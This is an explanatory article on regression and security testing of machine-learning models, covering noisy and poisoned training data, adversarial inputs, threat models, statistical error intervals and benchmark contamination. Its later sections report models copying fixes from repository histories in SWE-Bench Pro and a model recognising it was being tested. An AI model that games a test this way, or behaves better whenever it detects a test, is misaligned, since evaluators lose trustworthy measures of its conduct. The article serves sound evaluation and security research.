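# Regression testing and security testing of machine-learning models: noisy and poisoned training data, normal and adversarial test inputs

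## The four tests and what each one measures

Testing a machine-learning model means checking whether a program that learned its behaviour from examples behaves as its developers require. Regression testing checks how the model works under ordinary conditions, including accidental faults, while security testing checks how it behaves when someone chooses its data or inputs to make it fail. Either kind of problem can enter through the examples the model learns from or through the inputs it receives afterwards, so there are four tests. They measure tolerance of noisy training data, resistance to poisoned training data, error on normal test inputs and error on adversarial test inputs.

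The simplest case is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Its developers start with training data, a collection of inputs that a person or some other source has labelled with their classes. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the labels. The developers keep other labelled examples back as test data and run the model on them after training. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, lists a third portion, validation data, which developers use to tune the learning algorithm's settings. If they tuned those settings on the test data, the test score would be misleadingly high, because they would have picked the settings that did well on those examples.

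All of this assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from a single probability distribution, and that the inputs the model receives in use come from the same distribution. If so, a few thousand test examples can represent millions of future inputs. The assumption often fails by accident, for instance when users' cameras differ from the one that took the training pictures. An attacker can also violate it deliberately, before or after training.

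The calculations use a hypothetical classifier, with invented numbers, that sorts images into 10 classes. The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the test set has 10,000, 1,000 per class. A model that has learned nothing and guesses at random has an expected error rate of 90%. Each misclassified test image adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, and 500 training images are 1% of the training set.

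### From a file parser to a learned model

The distinction between regression testing and security testing comes from ordinary software. A file parser, for example, might read a picture file and extract the width, height and pixels. To check that it works for ordinary users, a tester collects pictures from common cameras and editing programs, runs the parser on them and compares the output with the known contents. She then writes malformed files, including one whose header gives the length of the pixel data as 40,000 bytes when only 40 follow. A parser that doesn't check the length reads past the end of the data, and either crashes or returns whatever was next in memory. No camera would produce such a file, but an attacker could write one, and a single file is enough to exploit the missing check.

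Testers often generate these files with a fuzzer. Loyola Marymount University's *Security and Testing* describes a fuzzer as a program that makes valid, invalid, partly valid and completely random inputs to try to expose memory leaks, overflows and similar faults. Even when the fuzzer draws files at random, the tester reports a single crash in a million files as a finding, rather than reporting the average result.

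The four-test scheme for learning systems goes back at least to August 2017 and to Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Song (2017), in *AI and Security in Cyber Physical Systems*, first tabulated the case of traditional software. Regression testing runs the program on normal inputs, so that normal users do not meet errors; security testing runs it on abnormal or adversarial inputs, so that attackers do not find errors they can exploit. Her next slide had the table for learning systems. Slightly shortened, it reads:

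| | Regression testing | Security testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Train on noisy data, to estimate resilience to noise | Train on poisoned data, to estimate resilience to poison |
| **Testing** | Test on normal inputs, to estimate generalisation error | Test on abnormal or adversarial inputs, to estimate resilience to them |

The agenda of FORCES (2017), a research project that met at Berkeley that August, lists Song's talk for the 23rd. Her slides for a software conference that November, *AI and Security*, repeat both tables unchanged. In December 2018, she told a workshop on robust machine learning that developers should do both kinds of testing, according to the National Academies' *Plenary Session* (2019).

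The table for learning systems has a training row because a fault in the training data can affect a model the way a fault in code affects other software. A programmer writes a parser's rules, but a learned model's decision logic comes from applying a training procedure to data, according to Zhang and colleagues. Noisy training data contains errors that arise independently of the model, such as a labeller's slip or a picture filed in the wrong folder. Poisoned training data contains examples that an attacker has added or changed to alter the resulting model.

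Song uses "regression testing" for any check that a system works normally, even if it has only one version. Most software engineers would find this odd, because the usual meaning is narrower. TU Wien's *Secure Software Programming* defines it as a test that a program has not "regressed", meaning that new capabilities have not damaged the old ones. Zhang and colleagues use the term this way too, for the tests that developers run after a repair to confirm that it solved the problem and introduced no new one. Version comparison is a less ambiguous name for this narrower sense. For a parser, it means running last month's files through this month's build; for a classifier, it includes counting negative flips, the inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

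Version comparison does not exclude security, either. Lecture slides from the University of Porto describe security tests that run alongside functional tests as part of automated regression testing. A developer who keeps the file with the false length and reruns it on every build is doing exactly that. (Statisticians have a third use for the word: for them regression is the prediction of a number, where classification is the prediction of a class. A paper on "poisoning regression models" is about that, and has nothing to do with regression testing.)

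### The four quantities

The four tests can be compared using shared notation, in which x is an input, y is its correct label and P is the distribution that such pairs come from. D is the training set, which has 50,000 pairs in the invented example. A is the training procedure, including its code and settings, and A(D) is the model it produces from D. Training usually involves random choices, so a careful tester averages over several runs. The letter f stands for one finished model. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 0 when the model's answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the average loss is the error rate. Training mostly uses a smoother loss, because a count of mistakes doesn't show which small changes to the parameters would help. E[ ] means the expected value, which is the average over random draws.

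**Error on normal inputs.** This is the generalisation error:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

The share of the 10,000 test images that the model gets wrong is an estimate of its error over P, which nobody can compute exactly because P is unknown. Subtracting the error on the training images from this estimate gives the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the model does on images it has not seen.

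**Error on adversarial inputs.** For each input x, let Φ(x) be the set of versions of x that an attacker may submit, with x itself among them. The symbol follows Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against learning systems, who use it for the space of possible modifications. Then

R_adv(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in Φ(x) ].

For the invented classifier, Φ(x) might contain every image in which no pixel's brightness differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. The maximum is 1 if the model misclassifies any of those images and 0 otherwise, so R_adv is the share of original images for which an unlimited search of Φ(x) would find a misclassified version. Robust accuracy is one minus R_adv. The formula keeps the original label y for the altered image, which is valid only if the changes are too small to alter the correct answer. If an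 attacker repaints a stop sign as a yield sign, for example, "yield" becomes the correct answer, but the formula would still count it as an error.

**Error after training on noisy data.** Let D̃ be a randomly corrupted copy of D. In the invented example the corruption might pick 500 training images at random and give each one of its nine wrong labels, again at random. Then

R_noise(A) = E[ R(A(D̃)) ], averaged over the random corruptions.

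The noise goes only into the training data. The R inside the brackets is still the error on correctly labelled normal inputs. The test measures how far R_noise rises above R(A(D)), the error after training on the original data.

**Error after training on poisoned data.** Let Ψ(D) be the set of all training sets that an attacker could turn D into within the attack budget, for instance by changing any 500 labels. Then

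R_poison(A) = max R(A(D′)) over all D′ in Ψ(D).

This version fits an attacker who wants the model to make more mistakes overall. Other attackers want the model to misread one particular photograph, or want a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. These attackers would rather leave R unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, observes that developers can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning because it causes a large drop in ordinary performance figures, whereas targeted and backdoor poisoning harm only a small set of chosen inputs. For targeted and backdoor attacks, the tester has to replace R with another measure, such as the share of images containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

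### An average against a maximum

The formulas for the regression tests contain only averages, while those for the security tests contain a maximum, so they can give very different errors for the same model. In an extreme version of the invented classifier, each of the 10,000 test images has 1,000 permitted altered versions, and the model gets 997 of them right and three wrong. A tester who picks one version of each image at random will see an error of about 0.3%. An attacker who searches through the versions will find a misclassified one for every image, so the worst-case error is 100%.

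On the training side, there are about 10¹⁶⁹¹ ways to put wrong labels on exactly 500 of 50,000 images when each image has nine possible wrong labels. Random draws mostly resemble one another because the 500 errors are spread over the 90 ways of mistaking one class for another, with an average of five or six each. An attacker can instead use all 500 to mislabel one class as another, which affects a tenth of that class's training images. A tester who trains on 20 random corruptions will therefore get a decent estimate of the average effect but learn almost nothing about the worst case. Finding bad cases takes a search, and even a good search may miss the worst one, so passing an attack does not rule out a more damaging corruption.

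The maximum is at least as large as the average when both are taken over the same possibilities. R(f) is at most R_adv(f), because Φ(x) includes the unaltered image. R_noise(A) is at most R_poison(A) if the noise stays within the attacker's budget. Noise that corrupts exactly 500 labels stays within a budget of 500, but noise that corrupts each label independently with a probability of 1% averages 500 errors and exceeds 500 in nearly half the draws, so the inequality is no longer guaranteed.

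A model with a large generalisation error therefore cannot have a small adversarial error, but one with a small generalisation error may still have a large adversarial error. Biggio and Roli give an example with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when there is no attack, but it loses that advantage as the attack gets stronger, so a developer who expects attacks may prefer the other.

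The maximum is also inside the average in R_adv but outside it in R_poison. This is because an adversarial attacker sees each image and picks a separate change for it, while a poisoning attacker must choose one altered training set before training and can't change it for each input the model later receives.

### Judging a procedure and judging a model

R and R_adv are functions of a finished model f, while R_noise and R_poison are functions of a training procedure A. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that executing the tests involves building a model when the tests are training data and running an existing model when they are test data.

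So the tests in the training row take far more compute. To estimate R_noise for the invented classifier at four levels of noise, with five random corruptions at each level and three training runs on each corruption, the developers must train and measure 60 models, then discard them. Searching for the most harmful poison takes even more compute. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers pose this search as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation is nested in another. The outer search runs over possible poisoned examples, and scoring each candidate requires finding the model that training on it would produce. For a large network, doing this in full for many candidates takes too much compute to be practical.

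The tests also differ in what their results apply to. Tests on normal and adversarial inputs evaluate a finished model, so a company that downloads one without its training data or code can still run them. Tests with noisy and poisoned data evaluate the training procedure, which that company cannot rerun. A good result on a procedure does not show that any particular model is free of poisoning. It may show that training would have withstood a certain attack with 500 altered labels, but somebody may have altered 5,000 before the model was trained. Checking for that requires inspecting the data or the model itself.

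### What a threat model states

R_adv and R_poison are maxima, so they are undefined until we specify what they range over. R_adv needs Φ, and R_poison needs Ψ and a measure of what the attacker wants to achieve. A threat model supplies these by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Without one, a security result is close to meaningless, because "the model resists poisoning" could refer to five altered labels or five thousand.

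Biggio and Roli split the attacker's goal into three questions. The first is what kind of violation the attacker wants. In an integrity violation, the attacker gets past the system without disturbing its normal operation; in an availability violation, legitimate users lose its normal functions; and in a privacy violation, the attacker extracts private information about the system, its users or its data. The second question is whether the attacker cares about particular samples (a targeted attack) or any samples (an indiscriminate one). The third is whether the model must give a specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. Researchers often confuse the last two. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack on test inputs "targeted" when the attacker selects the wrong class, but they use "targeted poisoning" for poisoning aimed at a small number of selected samples. It helps to check which meaning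 a paper uses before comparing its success rates with those in other papers.

Biggio and Roli list four things that an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A grey-box attacker knows only part of this, typically the features and the type of algorithm, and typically gathers similar data to train a surrogate model to practise on. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. Black-box attacks are commonly described as zero-knowledge, but Biggio and Roli object because someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and someone attacking an animal classifier can guess what was in the training pictures.

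The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but testers use it to test the system against worst-case adversaries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Their definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence under test.

Capability is the part that turns into Φ and Ψ. Biggio and Roli ask whether the attacker can influence the training data as well as the test data, or the test data alone, and what constraints the application puts on the changes. A malware author, for example, can rewrite a malicious program to get past a detector but has to leave it able to do its damage. The NIST taxonomy has a finer list of six capabilities, which map onto the four tests only in part:

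| Capability in the NIST taxonomy | What the attacker can do | Where it enters the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training examples | Poisoned training data |
| Label limit | Nothing to the labels: this is a restriction, under which someone else labels the attacker's examples | Poisoned training data, with a smaller Ψ |
| Testing data control | Alter inputs to the deployed model | Adversarial test inputs |
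| Query access | Submit inputs and read the predictions | Adversarial test inputs, for black-box attackers |
| Model control | Change the parameters directly | None |
| Source code control | Change the learning code or its libraries | None |

Backdoor attacks belong to both rows, so a test for them has to combine the two. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in some training examples and later present it in an input. The NIST document, AI 100-2 E2025, is voluntary guidance from March 2025, and NIST plans to revise it every year.

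A usable threat model for poisoning the invented classifier might assume an attacker who wants the highest possible error over all ten classes. The attacker knows the training images and the learning algorithm, but not the random choices made during training. He can change the labels of up to 500 of the 50,000 training images, but not the images themselves, and has no access to the model afterwards. If the threat model omitted any of these details, two competent testers could report very different numbers for the same procedure.

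### Three cases near the border

Suppose a tired labeller marks 500 wolves as dogs. These errors are noise, even though they are far from uniform. The labeller confuses two similar classes but never calls a wolf a lorry, so a noise test that spreads wrong labels evenly over all classes would model the errors badly. A better test would generate D̃ with a random process that makes the mistakes real labellers make. The same applies to a labeller who deliberately clicks at random to finish sooner and get paid, because he may be cheating his employer but isn't trying to influence the model.

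Suppose a second labeller marks the same 500 wolves as dogs because she wants wolves to get past the finished system. This is poisoning, of the kind Vassilev and colleagues call label flipping, and both the training file and the resulting model could be identical to the first ones. A tester can't always tell the two cases apart from the labels alone. They differ in how the errors arose, and so in what other errors the tester has to allow for. The careless labeller will keep making his usual mistakes, while the hostile one will choose whichever 500 labels serve her best and can move on to something else if the developers fix the wolves. How much she achieves depends on her goal. Vassilev and colleagues note that ruining a model's overall performance by flipping labels may take a large percentage of poisoned samples, while a few mislabelled examples can be enough to change the answer on a chosen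 input.

The remaining case is a user who photographs her own dog and gets the answer "wolf". Her picture is a normal test input because it comes from the ordinary range of inputs and she did not choose it to make the model fail. The mistake is one of the errors that R(f) averages over, even if the answer looks absurd. The NIST taxonomy does not cover such failures, since it defines attacks as deliberate interference and excludes plain inaccuracy. But if she posts the picture online and somebody else submits it unaltered because it fails, it belongs to security testing, because selecting inputs for failure replaces the average error with the maximum.

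Real attackers often do little more than that. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

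## Measuring error on normal test inputs

A tester can estimate R(f), the error on normal inputs, with only a finished model and some labelled examples that the developers didn't use to build it. The invented classifier gets 9,500 of its 10,000 test images right, so its estimated error is 5.0%. The reliability of this estimate depends on where the images came from and what the developers did with them before measuring the error.

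### Choosing the images and scoring once

The tester first writes down the population the estimate covers. For the invented classifier, this might be photographs that customers will take with their phones over the next year, each showing one object from the ten classes. She also has to decide whether blurred pictures count and who picks the correct class when two people disagree.

Studies that skip this step are hard to compare. For example, three studies of intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for attacks in network traffic, disagree about which algorithm is best. One measured 99.9% accuracy for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 98% for two kinds of neural network, while the other two each ranked a different neural network first. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, argues that differences in evaluation design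 explain the contradiction better than differences between the algorithms, and advises researchers to state the population a result generalises to. Le didn't rerun the studies, so this explanation is an inference from how they differ.

Next, the tester splits the data into a training set and a test set. Suppose the 60,000 images came from 600 customers with 100 images each. If she assigns images at random, nearly every customer will have images in both sets, and the model may do well by recognizing a customer's kitchen floor. The test would then estimate the error on new images from existing customers. To estimate the error for new customers, she should put all the images from 500 customers in the training set and all the images from the other 100 in the test set. If next year's images are likely to differ from this year's, she should instead train on the older images and test on the newest.

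The developers then set aside 5,000 of the training images as validation data for tuning the settings. They run the model on the test set only once, after they have chosen it. If they dislike the score and change the model, the test set has become a second validation set. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, add an independent test set at the end of their workflow for a similar reason. Developers usually repair a model by retraining it on the inputs it failed, so those inputs can no longer measure its error.

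With only 500 labelled images, cross-validation is usually better than a single split. A test set of 100 would give an interval of about four points either side of a 5% error, and it would leave a fifth of the data out of training. In five-fold cross-validation, the developers divide the 500 images into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been the test set, so every image has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.

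This takes five training runs, and the average score measures how well the training procedure works with 400 images, rather than how well any one finished model works. The training sets also overlap heavily, so an interval calculated as if the five scores were independent tends to be too narrow. Related images still have to stay in the same group. If the developers also want to choose settings, they need to split each training portion again, which is called nested cross-validation.

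### How precise the estimate is

If the n test images are independent draws from the population, and R̂ is the share the model gets wrong, an approximate 95% interval for the true error is

R̂ ± 1.96 × √( R̂(1 − R̂) / n ).

With R̂ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the square root is 0.00218 and the interval is 5.0% plus or minus 0.43 percentage points, or about 4.6% to 5.4%. If the tester drew many test sets of this size and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error. The approximation is poor when the model makes very few errors, a problem the Clopper–Pearson interval avoids by using exact binomial probabilities. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval and notes that with 10,000 images it extends at most about one percentage point either side of the estimate.

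Pictures from the same customer are not independent, because one bad camera can cause dozens of errors. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pictures per customer and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two pictures from one customer. With 100 pictures per customer and a correlation of 0.02, the variance nearly triples and the interval widens to about 4.3% to 5.7%.

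When a model makes no errors on n test inputs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is known exactly. The tester can instead find the largest error rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of n correct answers in a row. That chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Zero errors on 10,000 images therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 0.03%, while zero errors on 60 images gives a limit of 5%. To show at this confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million inputs without a failure.

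For the same reason, a small subgroup needs its own interval. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test images are night-time pictures and the model gets 10 of them wrong. The exact interval for night-time error is 4.9% to 17.6%, so the true rate could be close to the overall 5% or more than three times as high. She can learn almost nothing about this from the narrow interval for the whole test set, because only 1% of the images are night-time pictures. If she checks many subgroups, she should also expect some false alarms, since about one in twenty correctly calculated 95% intervals will miss the true value.

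### What the general bounds add

Statistical learning theory offers guarantees that hold for any distribution P. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, which for a model fixed before the test gives

P( |R̂ − R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives t = 0.0136, so the interval is 3.6% to 6.4%, about three times as wide as the binomial one. The inequality is looser because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and does not account for a proportion near 5% varying less than one near 50%.

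A uniform-convergence bound covers a whole collection of models at once, so it still applies if the developers choose a model after looking at the data. For M models, adding up the M probabilities of failure gives

t = √( ln(2M / 0.05) / 2n ).

If the developers choose 1,000 models before testing and score them all on the same 10,000 test images, there is a 95% probability that every score will be within 2.3 percentage points of its true value.

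But theorists mostly want to apply such bounds to the training data, where the collection of models has to include every model that training could have produced. A small network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives t = 14.9, so the bound allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 1,490 percentage points. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, this bound rules out nothing. Reducing t to 0.05, or five percentage points, would take about 4.4 billion training images.

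More refined bounds replace the number of models with a measure of how flexibly the models can fit data, such as the VC dimension, but these bounds are usually also too loose to use for large networks. A held-out test avoids the problem because the developers choose one model before they look at the test images, so M = 1.

### Copies and wrong labels

These intervals account only for chance in which test images were drawn, not for flaws in the images or their labels. A larger test set with the same flaws would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

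Suppose customers often press the shutter twice, so that 2,000 of the 10,000 test images are near-copies of training images. The invented classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong and 6% of the other 8,000. Its measured error is then (20 + 480) / 10,000 = 5.0%, but its error on new pictures is 6%, well outside the interval. To prevent this leakage, the developers should look for near-copies before they split the data and put each group of copies entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They should also use only the training set to compute any averages they use to adjust the images.

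Wrong test labels are common even in well-known datasets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten of them. For each dataset, the researchers used a model's predicted probabilities on examples it had not trained on to estimate how often examples of one class were labeled as another, and therefore how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that many examples, choosing those where the model most strongly preferred another class to the given label. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, reviewed each flagged example, and the researchers counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, the workers reviewed only a sample of the flagged examples.

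They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.54% for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It was 5.83% for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the unflagged examples. They also include more than plain mistakes, since the workers agreed on a single different label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. For the rest, the workers saw both proposed classes, saw neither, or could not agree.

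Wrong test labels can change a score by more than the sampling error. Suppose 100 of the invented classifier's 10,000 test labels are wrong. On those 100 images, the model gives the true class 90 times, repeats the wrong label four times, and gives some other wrong answer six times. The test counts the 90 correct answers as errors and the four repeated mistakes as successes, so the true number of errors is 500 − 90 + 4 = 414, an error rate of 4.1%, which is below the interval.

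Wrong test labels can also make the worse model score higher. Northcutt and colleagues compared models on the mislabelled examples alone, and found that larger models agreed more often with the original labels but less often with the corrected ones. They attribute this to larger models reproducing systematic labelling mistakes. Correcting the labels didn't change the rankings on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, but they calculated that if mislabelled examples made up an extra 6% of the ImageNet test data, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A developer whose dataset is noisier than ImageNet could therefore pick the worse model, and would only find out by correcting the test labels.

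### Answers that the model has already seen

These problems are harder to avoid with language models. The models learn from enormous amounts of public text and code, which may include the test questions and answers. Testing them on open-ended work also requires automatic grading, which can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to measure models' coding ability, turned out to have both problems. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch. Hidden tests then check that the patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

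OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. For one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the bug report, so a working patch that uses any other name fails.

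The 59.4% covers only the problems the auditors examined, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 they did not audit may contain further flaws. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page describing the research organisation's own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

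OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning test material in a model's training data. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report did not specify, and the model referred in its written reasoning to the release in which the project had added it. The researchers then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

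This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. Strict tests also lower scores, while memorised answers raise them. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model with no such knowledge could score at most 83.6%, so gains near that level would be hard to interpret.

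OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that picked 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Some of the tests were so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. This error favours the model, and auditors can easily miss it if they only look at failures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. The estimates differ partly because "unsolvable" is narrower than "broken".

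A model can also find the answer during the test. A project's version history contains the fix that a human later wrote. Some models copied solutions from these histories in SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark for this reason. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access.

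Language models can also sometimes recognise that someone is testing them. In the case of the unspecified parameter, OpenAI found the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior" in GPT-5.2's reasoning. Recognising the test affected only which code the model wrote there, but it could be more serious in a test of honesty or caution, because a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test will have a lower error in testing than in use. More test questions of the same kind won't correct this. Testers can make the questions resemble real requests and check a sample of the model's ordinary use for the same failures.

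### Using one test set for years

Even a clean, secret test set becomes a less reliable measure of error if developers keep choosing models by their scores on it. Suppose the invented classifier's developers train 100 versions, each with a true error of 5.0%, and report whichever does best on the 10,000 test images. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best would show an error of about 4.5% by luck. In practice, similar models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect.

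Recht and colleagues checked how much almost ten years of tuning models against the public CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images had distorted the scores. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the same larger collection as the original. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, mostly with the original search method and from a similar period, and had Mechanical Turk workers select the ones that showed the right object. They ran a broad range of existing models on both the old and new images.

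All the models did worse on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% accuracy to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could not explain drops of this size. For CIFAR-10, a straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%.

The invented classifier has the same numbers of classes and images as CIFAR-10. If it followed this line, its accuracy would fall from 95.0% to about 87.9%. Its error would then be about 12%, above the interval's upper limit of 5.4%.

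The models with the highest old scores generally lost the least, and the ranking hardly changed. For ImageNet the slope was 1.11, again greater than one. If overuse of the old test sets had caused the drops, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore conclude that overuse is an unlikely explanation, though they cannot rule out a penalty that affected all models equally. One possible reason for the small effect is that the usual training methods produce a limited variety of models, perhaps few enough for a uniform-convergence bound to hold on the test set. The results are reassuring for two image benchmarks, but they don't justify reusing a small test set elsewhere.

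### When the inputs change

The remaining factor is the images themselves. Mechanical Turk workers had judged many more photographs than the new ImageNet test set needed, so Recht and colleagues could build three versions of it that differed in how many workers had selected each image. All three versions had correct labels and came from the same pool.

| How the researchers chose images | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
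|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most-selected images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice in cleaning the data therefore moved average accuracy by about 14 points. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst models tested, excluding AlexNet (the oldest neural network tested) and others of similar accuracy. This is a strong reason to measure distribution shift, a difference between the test population and the population in use, separately. The tester keeps 5.0% as the estimate for the original population and reports the error on each new population next to it, with its own interval. Averaging the errors into one score would hide which population raised it.

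Papers use different terms for performance on normal inputs. Ghamizi and colleagues call performance on the original distribution "correctness" and use "generalization" only for performance on a slightly different distribution. None of the 30 software-engineering papers they analysed measured whether its method improved generalization in this sense.

A cheaper way to study shift is to damage existing test images artificially. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, including blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. They called the result ImageNet-C. To score a model on one type of corruption, they added up its error rates at the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet:

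CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error is a model's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruption types and given as a percentage. ResNet-50's score of 76.7 means that its error was, on average, 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it got 76.7% of images wrong.

ResNet-50's error on undamaged images was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Its corruption score was 77% of AlexNet's, a much smaller improvement. VGG-11 had a lower clean error than AlexNet but did worse on pixelated images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each model's error rose above its own clean error, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. They describe corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. Their average weights all 15 corruption types equally, although a camera in real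 use may be exposed to fog once a year and blur every day.

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions because the models of the time had learned from clean ImageNet pictures. Many newer models train on billions of web images, many of which contain blur and JPEG artefacts. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model has seen such damage before. The paper introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tests 58 models on them. One large model classified 99.8% of the undamaged images correctly, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers. After further training on the same distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4%, so the damaged images still contained enough information to classify many of them. The increase also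 shows that a model's score says little about how it handles unfamiliar damage if it has trained on the test's distortions.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers on most of the distortions. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on damaged images. A customer's phone won't produce a mosaic like this, so the benchmark measures how well models cope with unfamiliar damage in general and can't predict their error in any particular use.

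*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still uses ImageNet-V2, the test set from the replication, along with sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. It also uses ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard models often misclassify. Error on ImageNet-A does not estimate R(f), because the set is a collection of hard cases. Researchers also apply corruption tests to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) argues that these tests mainly measure perception and leave the reliability of the reasoning largely untested. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a broader account of these models, adds that most of their benchmarks still use everyday photographs and generic questions, and rarely vary the wording.

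Artificial damage may now be most useful for deciding which physical tests to run. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from screens and paper prints. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the pictures it had originally classified correctly by the probability it gave the correct class under artificial corruption. Retesting the 20% with the lowest probabilities found, on average, 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean picture found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would find about 20%. Even with the corruption-based ranking, retesting only a fifth of the pictures missed more than half of the print failures.

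## Checking that a new version has not become worse

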